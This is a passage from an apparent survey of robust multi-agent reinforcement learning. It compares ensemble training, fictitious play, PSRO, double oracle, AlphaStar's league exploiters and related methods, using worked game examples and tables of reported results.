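Wang's result is for coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions and no agent expects to gain by opting out in advance. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but strangers are unlikely to have a mediator they all obey. The result also assumes that the learner can query the simulator about any state and action. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) drop that assumption in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*. Their agents learn from play alone and can use general function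 approximators such as neural networks. In their experiments, the robust agents coped much better with altered transition dynamics than agents trained without robustness, but the experiments did not test them against new opponents.

Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on tasks such as robot hands, drone swarms and traffic control. Policies robust to noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. In half of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate affected results more than the choice of algorithm. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods such as MADDPG and M3DDPG, especially when one of them is sensitive to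 its step size.

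## The case for training against many opponents

Supporters of ensemble training start from the co-players that an agent is likely to meet. Strangers may follow other conventions or play badly, but few of them choose every action to hurt the agent, and preparing for the rare one that does can cost reward with everyone else. The agent therefore trains with $K$ varied co-players, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$, and maximises its average return:

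$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \sigma_k).$$

Training against many opponents uses the average target, with equal prior probability on every member of the population. Its supporters expect broad experience to carry over to co-players outside the population. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) argue that the more strategies a population covers, the more likely a new partner is to resemble one the agent has already trained with.

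Suppose an agent and a partner play ten rounds of the matching game, earning 10 points each time they choose the same letter. The population has one partner that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. An agent that always chooses A earns 100 points with one and 0 with the other, an average of 50. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice earns 95 points on average with either. The security strategy, a coin flip in every round, earns only 50 on average.

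The copying agent has an expected score of only 5 points with a partner that switches letters every round, compared with 50 for the coin-flipper. On the ensemble view, such a partner is too rare to justify giving up 45 points with each of the other partners. The example also shows that an agent benefits most from a varied population if it can remember how its partner has behaved and adapt.

### Policy ensembles in MADDPG

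Lowe and colleagues added ensembles to MADDPG to stop agents from overfitting to their competitors. Each agent $i$ has $K$ sub-policies, $\mu_i^{(1)}, \dots, \mu_i^{(K)}$, and uses one of them, drawn at random, for a whole episode. Its objective is the average return over these draws:

$$J_e(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \text{unif}(1,K)}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t \,\Big|\, \mu_i^{(k)}\Big].$$

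The opponents draw their sub-policies in the same way, so with $K = 3$ on each side there are nine possible pairings in a match. Each sub-policy has to perform well against every sub-policy on the other side.

MADDPG learns from stored experience, which it keeps in a replay buffer. Since different sub-policies act in different episodes, each has its own buffer $\mathcal{D}_i^{(k)}$ and learns from that alone:

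$$\nabla_{\theta_i^{(k)}} J_e = \frac{1}{K}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i^{(k)}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i^{(k)}} \mu_i^{(k)}(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i^{(k)}(o_i)}\Big].$$

Lowe and colleagues used two sub-policies in predator-prey and three in keep-away and in cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover several landmarks. To speed up learning, they had all agents on the same side use the same policy in each episode. They reported results for physical deception instead of cooperative navigation, which has no adversary to test against.

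The fairest comparison pairs an ensemble with a single policy, because the two sides then come from separate training runs and neither has the advantage of familiarity. These are the averages over 1,000 trials:

| Game | Measure | Ensemble adversary against single-policy agents | Single-policy adversary against ensemble agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | Frames the adversary holds the goal | 8.35 | 7.74 |
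| Physical deception | Frames the adversary holds the goal | 5.55 | 4.10 |
| Predator-prey | Times the predators touch the adversary | 0.125 | 0.211 |

A high score is better for the adversary in the first two games, and a low score is better in predator-prey, where the adversary is the prey. In every game, each side did better when it had the ensemble and the other side did not. The difference was only about 8% in keep-away but much larger in the other two games. However, the opponents in these matches had not trained to beat the ensemble, so the results are evidence of how it performs against unfamiliar opponents but don't show how exploitable it was.

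### Opponents from the past

Earlier versions of an agent's policy can also serve as opponents, because each plays a little differently. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues used these versions in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) to train simulated bodies in physical contests such as sumo wrestling. When each agent trained only against its opponent's latest version, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing the opponent at random from older versions made training more stable.

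To find out how far back to go, they trained sumo wrestlers by self-play and drew opponents from between iteration $\delta v$ and the current iteration $v$. With $\delta = 1$ the opponent is always the latest version, and with $\delta = 0$ it can be any version since the start. Policies trained with different values of $\delta$ then wrestled one another, and the remaining matches were draws:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
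|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of training | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All of training | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of past versions to train against differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant, which has a stable four-legged body, is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. Adding opponents helps only if the agent can learn from competing against them.

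Old versions of one policy may still behave alike. After very long training, the wrestlers did well against particular opponents but poorly against opponents from other random seeds. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained a pool of three policies together, with each facing a randomly chosen current or past version of a policy in the pool. For comparison, they trained three policies separately by self-play. At each stage of training, they took the policy with the highest recent training reward from each group and had the two wrestle 800 times. The pool's humanoid did much better than the self-play humanoid, but the two ants were about equal. Bansal and colleagues think this is probably because ants from different runs behave too much alike for a pool to add variety.

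Training against opponents also carried over to resisting wind. A sumo-trained humanoid that had never encountered wind stayed up for 372 steps on average in the weakest wind tested, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained to walk without an opponent. The difference may come from the task as much as from the opponents, because the sumo humanoid had learned to hold its ground while the other had learned to move.

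### Fictitious self-play

Training against an opponent's past play has an older basis in game theory called fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything its opponent has done. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that responds only to the latest move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and can always be beaten by the next move in the cycle. Fictitious play reacts more slowly. After the opponent has played rock once and paper once, playing paper again earns 1/2 on average against that history, while scissors earns 0 and rock −1/2. The player still cycles through the moves, but it repeats each one for longer and longer, and the frequencies of the three moves approach one third each.

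Under fictitious play, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. Averaging over a broad enough history can therefore lead to the same policy as minimax training, although no single step optimizes against the worst case. The latest best response, unlike the average, may remain easy to exploit. Fictitious self-play adapts the idea to reinforcement learning by estimating both the best response and the average policy from games. Bansal and colleagues cite Heinrich and Silver (2016), who used it to approximate equilibria in zero-sum games such as poker. Policy-space response oracles and league training are later, related methods with more selective rules for which opponents to add and how often to play them.

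### Fictitious co-play

In a cooperative game, neither reaching an equilibrium nor training in a population prepares an agent for partners it hasn't trained with. When Carroll and colleagues tested agents with a simulated human cook, those from self-play and those from population-based training both fell well short of the reference agent. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains that agents who share a reward and learn together tend to end up playing the same way, so the population loses its variety.

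Fictitious co-play first trains 32 partners by self-play, in separate runs that differ only in the random seed. It saves each partner at three points: before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. It then trains a new agent with all 96 saved policies. These policies no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Different seeds produce partners with different conventions, and the saved versions add different levels of skill without extra training.

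Strouse and colleagues tested four kinds of agents in five Overcooked kitchens. They trained one by fictitious co-play, one by self-play, one in a population that learned together, and one with a model of human players as its partner. The fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups with every group of unfamiliar partners. One of these partners was a second model of human players, built from the half of the human data not used for the first. The fictitious co-play agent scored higher with this second model than the agent trained with the first, even though its own training used no human data.

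They also varied the partner population to find out which kind of diversity mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | All saved versions | Final versions only | All versions, varied networks | Final versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
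| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries with the model of human play. Removing them also cut the population from 96 policies to 32, which could account for part of the drop. But variety helped even when the population size was fixed. Both columns with only final versions have 32 partners, and varying the size and memory of the partners' networks raised the score in every row.

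The benefit of unskilled partners probably has more than one cause. An agent paired with an untrained cook must do all the work itself, so it cannot free-ride. Clumsy partners also lead it into kitchen states that it would never reach with experts, and Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that practice in such states helps in itself. The benefit extended to play with human partners. In an online study with 114 participants, people scored higher with a fictitious co-play agent than with any of the other agents, and they preferred it as a partner.

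### Cost and redundancy

Shen and How (2023) note in *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that an ensemble's computation and memory grow in proportion to its size, and that a robust policy may need a large ensemble. In MADDPG's version, ten sub-policies require ten networks and ten replay buffers for each agent. Each sub-policy also plays only a tenth of the episodes, so giving it as much practice as a single policy takes ten times as many episodes.

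Some of the computation used to train extra opponents may be wasted. Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that nothing in the average objective keeps the ensemble members distinct. If three of four opponents converge on the same behaviour, the agent faces only two distinct behaviours, and the average gives the repeated one a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4.

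#### Does the ensemble earn its cost?

Shen and How tested this in a small game of deception. An officer has to tag an enemy before it escapes into a river, but cannot see whether the other player is an enemy or an ally. Tagging an enemy earns 10 points and tagging an ally loses 20. The officer can spend points on a hint that is right 80% of the time, or watch where the other player goes. An enemy may run straight home, or walk towards the allies' base until it is close enough to the river to jump in.

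The ensemble had four opponents with different discount factors, from 0.9 to 0.9995. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value at 0.9 and almost all of it at 0.9995, so the opponent with the lowest factor is short-sighted. Shen and How trained one officer against all four opponents and four more officers against one opponent each. They then froze each officer and trained a new opponent against it.

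The officer trained with the ensemble had the lowest reward in training and the highest against its new opponent. One of the other officers had trained against an opponent with the same discount factor as the new opponents, 0.99, but its reward still fell sharply because two opponents with identical settings can learn different strategies.

#### Choosing the members

To get more variety, Shen and How gave the opponents different learning settings and added experience from randomly altered copies of their policies. They then searched for a smaller set of opponents that would still produce a robust officer, a procedure they call meta-optimisation. At each step, the search removes an opponent from the ensemble, restores one that it removed earlier, or swaps two. It scores the result by training a new opponent against the frozen officer and computing

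$$\rho = -r^p + \lambda_1 r^o + \lambda_2 K,$$

where $r^p$ is the officer's reward, $r^o$ is the new opponent's reward and $K$ is the number of opponents in the ensemble. A lower $\rho$ is better. Shen and How set $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, so each extra opponent has to improve the rewards by at least one point to be worth keeping.

The search uses simulated annealing, which always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The probability of accepting a change is

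$$p = \exp\!\big(\min\{0,\; \rho_{\text{old}} - \rho_{\text{new}}\}/T\big),$$

where the temperature $T$ falls from 30 to 0.2 during the search. Suppose that four opponents give $r^p = -15$ and $r^o = -70$, so that $\rho = 15 - 7 + 4 = 12$. Removing one of them changes the rewards to −17 and −68, so $\rho$ becomes $17 - 6.8 + 3 = 13.2$. The search accepts this worse ensemble with probability 0.96 at the highest temperature and 0.002 at the lowest.

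The officer's average rewards were:

| Training | With training opponents | With a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Single opponent | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| Varied ensemble | −15.0 | −15.6 |
| Varied ensemble with meta-optimisation | −13.2 | −14.4 |

Against a new opponent, the officer trained with the plain ensemble scored 0.9 points higher than the officer trained against a single opponent, and meta-optimisation added another 1.2. The single-opponent officer's reward fell by 4.7 points between training and testing, compared with 0.6 for the plain ensemble. These results come from one small game, but the test was harder than Lowe and colleagues' matches because each new opponent trained against the finished officer.

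Meta-optimisation combines the two approaches. It trains the officer for its average result and uses a newly trained adversary to evaluate the ensemble. Because the adversary maximises its own reward, it may miss the most harmful strategy. The search also trains an opponent for every ensemble it scores, which takes a lot of compute in larger games.

### One network for many policies

Implicit ensemble training, Shen and How's method from 2023, reduces the cost by storing the whole ensemble in one network. The network receives a random vector $z$, called a latent variable, along with the agent's observation, and outputs action probabilities $\pi(a \mid o, z)$. Each value of $z$ picks out a different policy, much as the index $k$ picks out a sub-policy in MADDPG's ensemble. The average over $K$ members becomes an average over $z$:

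$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\,J(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, z), \sigma)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\sigma$ for the opponents.

Using one network that takes $z$ as an input can save a lot of memory. Ten separate networks of 100,000 parameters each need a million parameters in total. Feeding an eight-number $z$ into a first layer of 64 units adds only 512 weights to a single network, and $z$ can take far more than ten values. The policies also share weights, so a skill they all need, such as keeping balance, does not have to be learned separately for each one.

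Shen and How build the network with a multi-task architecture, which is designed for a single network that performs several tasks. In competitive board games and robotic tasks, they report that it was more robust against unseen adversarial opponents than standard ensemble training and needed less experience and computation. This efficiency is a strong argument for the design, but the design does not guarantee a diverse ensemble. The network can learn to output the same actions for every value of $z$, which leaves the ensemble with only one distinct member.

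### How many partners, and how different

Once training partners are easy to produce, the agent's own ability to learn from them may become the limit. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) shows this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob then either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or declines and scores 0. He learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds.

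Each Alice has her own code, one of the 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers. A guess made without knowing the code scores −0.5 on average, so a Bob who ignores what he has seen can do no better than decline every time. If he keeps track, he can decline the first time he sees each of three letters, work out the fourth, and earn at least 13 points. As the pool of training partners grew, a single Bob trained with all of them did not learn to adapt this way and settled into a fixed policy that suited no partner especially well.

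Ni and colleagues' alternative is to train several specialists and choose among them during the game. They group partners by how well they play together, using the similarity

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)}{J(A_1, A_2) + J(B_1, B_2)},$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are two agents that trained together, and so are $B_1$ and $B_2$. If the original pairs earn 100 and 80 and the mixed pairs earn 60 and 30, the similarity is 0.5. Each group of partners gets its own specialist, and another set of networks predicts a new partner's intentions to decide which specialist should play.

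Both approaches were trained in Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen with pools that grew from 5 partners to 75, then tested with 25 new partners. The single agent improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more, so a single agent gets only part of the benefit of a larger pool. With a pool of ten, the specialists matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when each cook could see only part of the kitchen.

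The number of partners also matters less if they differ in the wrong ways. If two cooks only carry onions but walk different routes, a diversity measure based on movement counts them as different. Teiletche and colleagues instead use a large language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. An evaluator model then checks whether each program's play matches its description. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the training environments as well as the partners.

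Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents with scripted partners that none of the methods had used in training. The table shows each agent's score with its worst partner, averaged over five runs:

| Training population | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
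| Language-model programs | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

The zero scores for fictitious co-play contrast sharply with Strouse and colleagues' results. In Overcooked, its agents put no onions in the pots and concentrated on later steps such as serving, so they would deliver nothing with a partner that also added no onions. The agents trained with language-model programs divided their work almost evenly among the four steps, but their Overcooked score varied widely, with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6. Training with programs may have helped them because the test partners were also programs, while the other methods used neural networks as training partners.

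Larger populations of these programs were more diverse and raised the agent's score with its worst partner. Teiletche and colleagues trained the agent more often with partners it did badly with, because an agent that trains equally often with every partner can raise its average score by improving with easy partners while neglecting hard ones.

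## Methods that grow a population of opponents by seeking the worst one

Minimax and ensemble training can be combined. The agent trains with a population of opponents, as in ensemble training, but a worst-case search decides which opponents join it and how often the agent meets them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the two best-known methods of this kind, policy-space response oracles and league training, as versions of one template that differ in how they choose opponents.

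### Double oracle

The procedure is older than deep reinforcement learning. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors that an adversary had placed. This is a zero-sum game in which the robot chooses a path and the adversary chooses where to put the sensors. There are too many paths to list, but it is easy to find the best path against a known mixture of sensor placements. Their double oracle algorithm makes use of this:

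1. Start with one path and one placement.
2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the strategies found so far. The solution is an equilibrium mixture for each side.
3. Search all possible paths for the best reply to the adversary's mixture, and all possible placements for the best reply to the robot's.
4. Add both replies to the small game and repeat.

Step 3 also bounds the value of the full game. If the robot's loss is 8 when it takes its best path against the adversary's mixture, and 11 when the adversary chooses its best placement against the robot's mixture, the value lies between 8 and 11. When the two bounds meet, neither side can do better with any other strategy in the full game, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible placements, the algorithm finished in 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds. Solving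 the whole game as one linear program took 56.8 seconds.

### Policy-space response oracles

In a video game or a robotics task, no algorithm can compute an exact best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed after measuring how badly laser tag agents did with strangers, use reinforcement learning to approximate one. Each player has a population of policies, which starts with a single policy that acts at random. Each round has four steps:

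1. *Payoff table.* Play every combination of policies against each other and record the average rewards.
2. *Meta-strategy.* Use the table to compute $\sigma_i$, which gives a probability to each policy in player $i$'s population.
3. *Best response.* For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' meta-strategies:
$$\pi_i' \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}\big[\,U_i(\pi, \pi_{-i})\,\big].$$
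4. *Expansion.* Add the new policies to the populations, fill in the missing table entries and repeat.

The opponents' policies stay fixed during step 3, so the new policy faces an ordinary one-player problem. This step is ensemble training, with the meta-strategy as the prior over co-players. In a zero-sum game, the policy that earns the most against the opponents' mixture also lowers the mixture's payoff the most, so the step is also a search for the mixture's worst-case opponent.

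The rule for computing the meta-strategy determines which method results:

| Probability given to the opponent's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest | Iterated best response |
| Equal | Fictitious play |
| A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

The Nash rule can give some policies zero probability, and the new policy then gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried rules that give every policy at least a small probability. Another difficulty is that the payoff table needs $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. With ten policies per player, that is 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five.

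### A run of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players share one population, which starts with only Rock. Under the Nash rule, the run is short:

| Population | Nash mixture | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | 0 | Nothing earns more than 0 |

Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium of the second game is always to play Paper, and the best response to that is Scissors.

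The uniform rule gives equal probability to every policy added so far, including repeats:

| Population | Exploitability of the equal mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, Paper | 1/2 | Paper |
| Rock, Paper, Paper | 1/3 | Paper or Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors | 1/4 | Scissors |

As in the earlier example of fictitious play, the best response to an equal mix of Rock and Paper is Paper, so the uniform rule adds Paper a second time. Paper and Scissors then tie as best responses, each with an expected payoff of 1/3. Scissors is therefore the uniform rule's third or fourth addition, depending on how the tie is broken, but the Nash rule's second.

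The Nash rule finds the missing strategy sooner because it drops Rock as soon as Paper beats it, but in the second round its mixture is twice as exploitable as the equal one. The rule that generates good opponents may not produce the best final mixture. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the meta-strategy used in training from the one used in evaluation, and notes that standard PSRO typically uses the same rule for both. In this example, a designer could train with the uniform rule until Scissors appears, then solve the payoff table once to get the unexploitable mixture.

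### Which opponent to add

With exact best responses, the Nash rule reaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, but exploitability may rise along the way. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives an example in which the two players' total exploitability rises from 2 to 4 in one round. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that exploitability can rise by any amount. This matters in large games, where training usually stops long before convergence.

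The cause is that the Nash mixture is only safe against policies already in the population. Anytime PSRO restricts one player to the population $\Pi^r$ but lets the opponent use any policy in the full set $\Pi$:

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi^r)} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; U(\pi, \sigma),$$

where $U$ is the opponent's return and $\Delta(\Pi^r)$ is the set of mixtures over the population. With only Rock and Paper available, the solution is to play Paper two thirds of the time. Its exploitability is 1/3, compared with 1 for the Nash mixture and 1/2 for the equal one.

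Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this minimum the population exploitability and use it to judge which policy to add. They also prove that the population's own payoffs can be a poor guide for this choice. For any rule that computes its mixture from those payoffs, and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games the equilibrium uses just one strategy, and a rule that knew the full game could reach it in three additions.

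Global PSRO trains responses to several different mixtures in each round, estimates the population exploitability after adding each candidate, and keeps the candidate that lowers it the most. On Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with 13 cards and 153.6 million steps of experience for every method, it reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for the Nash rule and 0.230 for the uniform rule. The best variant that rewarded new policies for being different reached 0.149. In smaller games, picking a candidate at random removed much of Global PSRO's advantage. Variety therefore helped less than choosing the candidate that lowered estimated exploitability the most. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the Nash rule did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

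Double oracle may need too many rounds even when every round makes progress. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each pick a number, and the larger one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The best response to a player who always picks 7 is 8, even though the highest number beats every other, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has only a few dozen states but more than a million numbers to climb. Zhang and Sandholm add that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in very large games.

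#### How much to play a newcomer

A new policy also needs a probability. Online double oracle, a variant of the method, gradually shifts probability towards policies that do well, but resets all of them to equal weight whenever a new one is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. It calculates this weight from the policy's payoff against the opponent's average play so far. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one has a weight of 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each policy 1/3.

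This can give a newcomer too much probability, so Wang and colleagues also tried discounting the past. With a suitable discount, exploitability in matrix games, poker and Goofspiel could be much lower than with either the undiscounted version or the reset.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind applied these ideas on a much larger scale to StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. StarCraft strategies form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent in self-play can keep changing its strategy without getting stronger. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained their agent, AlphaStar, in a "league" with three kinds of agent, all of which began by imitating human players:

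- *Main agents* train to beat everyone. They play themselves, one another and frozen past versions of every agent in the league.
- *Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that beat the whole league.

DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player improve by exposing the player's flaws. They don't have to be good all-round players themselves. Once a main exploiter beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy as a new opponent. The exploiter then restarts from its initial imitation policy, which encourages it to find a different weakness.

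#### Prioritised sampling

Fictitious self-play chooses past opponents with equal probability, and so wastes many games on opponents that almost always lose. In AlphaStar's prioritised version, the chance of meeting opponent $B$ depends on $x_B$, the agent's win rate against it:

$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - x_B)^q}{\sum_C (1 - x_C)^q}.$$

The exponent $q$ controls how strongly sampling favours the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents:

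| Sampling | 90% win rate | 50% win rate | 20% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $q = 1$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $q = 2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $q = 8$ | 0% | 2% | 98% |

As $q$ grows, the method moves from close to ensemble training to close to minimax training over the population. Vinyals and colleagues describe the formula as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation. They chose it partly because exploiters' strategies are strong but rare, and an agent trained for its average result could ignore them. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) combines PSRO with prioritised sampling to train drones.

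Main agents trained against a mix of opponents, not only hard ones. About 35% of their games were self-play, 50% used prioritised sampling from the whole league, and 15% were against past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. In a smaller experiment with main agents only, self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1519, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%. An even split of self-play and prioritised sampling reached 1540 and raised that win rate to about 70%. Adding main exploiters to this mix raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

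#### Cost and remaining weaknesses

The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, and the league accumulated almost 900 frozen players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these anonymous games did not measure how well people could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

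The exploiters won less often against the main agents as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw the same decline when they rebuilt the league, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. Either change would lower the exploiters' win rate. Replays of AlphaStar's games against people support Huang, Wu and colleagues' explanation, since some top players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as Cannon Rush, an early attack with defensive towers.

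Huang and colleagues therefore gave their exploiters narrower tasks. Some exploiters refined a strategy that already worked well for the main agent, and others tried one that the main agent had hardly learned. Each agent in the league needed 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar, and the final agent won 35 of 65 games against four professional players. Huang and colleagues also trained their agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting, so the exploiters account for only part of these results.

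### The Minimax Exploiter

Exploiters are slow to train partly because they usually learn only at the end of a game whether they have won. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give them earlier feedback from the main agent's own value estimates. The main agent is frozen and its network is available, so the exploiter can check after every move how good the main agent's position looks. The exploiter's reward becomes

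$$r_t - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q_{\text{main}}(s_{t+1}, a),$$

where $r_t$ is the game's reward and $Q_{\text{main}}$ is the main agent's estimate of its return from each action. The second term disappears when the game ends. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the main agent should be good for the exploiter.

If a win is worth 10 points, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the exploiter loses about 0.06 points when the main agent values a position at +6 and gains about 0.06 when the main agent values it at −6. Bairamian and colleagues then shift this term down so that it is never positive, because an exploiter might otherwise prolong the game to keep collecting points instead of winning.

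The weight $\alpha$ is small because the main agent's estimates may be wrong, especially in positions where it is weak. An exploiter that relied entirely on its opponent's evaluation did well in tic-tac-toe, where that evaluation was perfect, but failed to learn Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead. The altered reward can also change which policy is optimal, so the exploiter may not learn the most damaging one.

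The largest test used duels between two knights in For Honor, a commercial fighting game. Bairamian and colleagues ran a small league on two GPUs, with one main agent and one main exploiter. The exploiter had to win 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent before it joined the opponent pool, and a new exploiter then started from scratch. In each of three 24-hour runs, the Minimax Exploiter produced 11 successful generations. Exploiters with a reward for landing hits or a penalty for being hit produced at most nine, and ordinary exploiters produced fewer. In a run of over 100 hours, the Minimax Exploiter produced 16 generations and the ordinary exploiter 13.

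The best main agent from each method then played each of the others 1,000 times. The one trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of its duels against the agent from the ordinary league, 70% against the agent whose exploiters avoided hits, and 66% against the one whose exploiters sought them. These are good results for a method that takes little compute, but none of the opponents had trained to beat the finished agents. The advantage may also depend on the game. In Atari Boxing, where being hit does little harm, rewarding punches worked better than the minimax reward.

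### When a population is large enough

A league makes progress only if beating its members leads to stronger play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that this holds for many games people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies arranged in the shape of a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up. Strategies of similar strength can beat one another in cycles. These cycles are few among the very worst strategies, very numerous in the middle, and few again among the best.

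In the simplest version of this model, strategies form separate layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose that Rock, Paper and Scissors form one layer and that Dynamite, in the layer above, beats all three. An agent that only has to beat its previous version can cycle within the lower layer forever. If it has to beat every member of a population containing all three, it must learn to play Dynamite.

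Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. If at least one member of the population is at or above the widest layer, progress is certain as long as each new policy beats every member and the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. If every member is below the widest layer, the population has to be as large as that layer, which is impossible in most real games. Go, for example, contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. This size requirement may explain why AlphaStar benefited so much from imitating people, because it started in a higher layer, where there should be fewer styles to cover.

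To test the idea, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents of varying strength in each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Training cycled when the population was small, but above some critical size it reached the strongest agents in almost every game. In the Disc game, an artificial game made up of cycles, no population size prevented cycling.

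The hypothesis explains why populations help, but a designer can't use it to choose a population's size. Doing so would require measuring the widest layer, which takes a search of the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

### What a finite population cannot guarantee

A mixture that no member of a population can exploit may still lose to a policy outside that population. How much this matters depends on which policies are missing. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which one player picks a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium needs all $2^k$ strings, but the first player loses at most 1% of the time by choosing uniformly at random among 100 of them. But in their bigger-number game, a population that lacks only the highest number has no defence against it.

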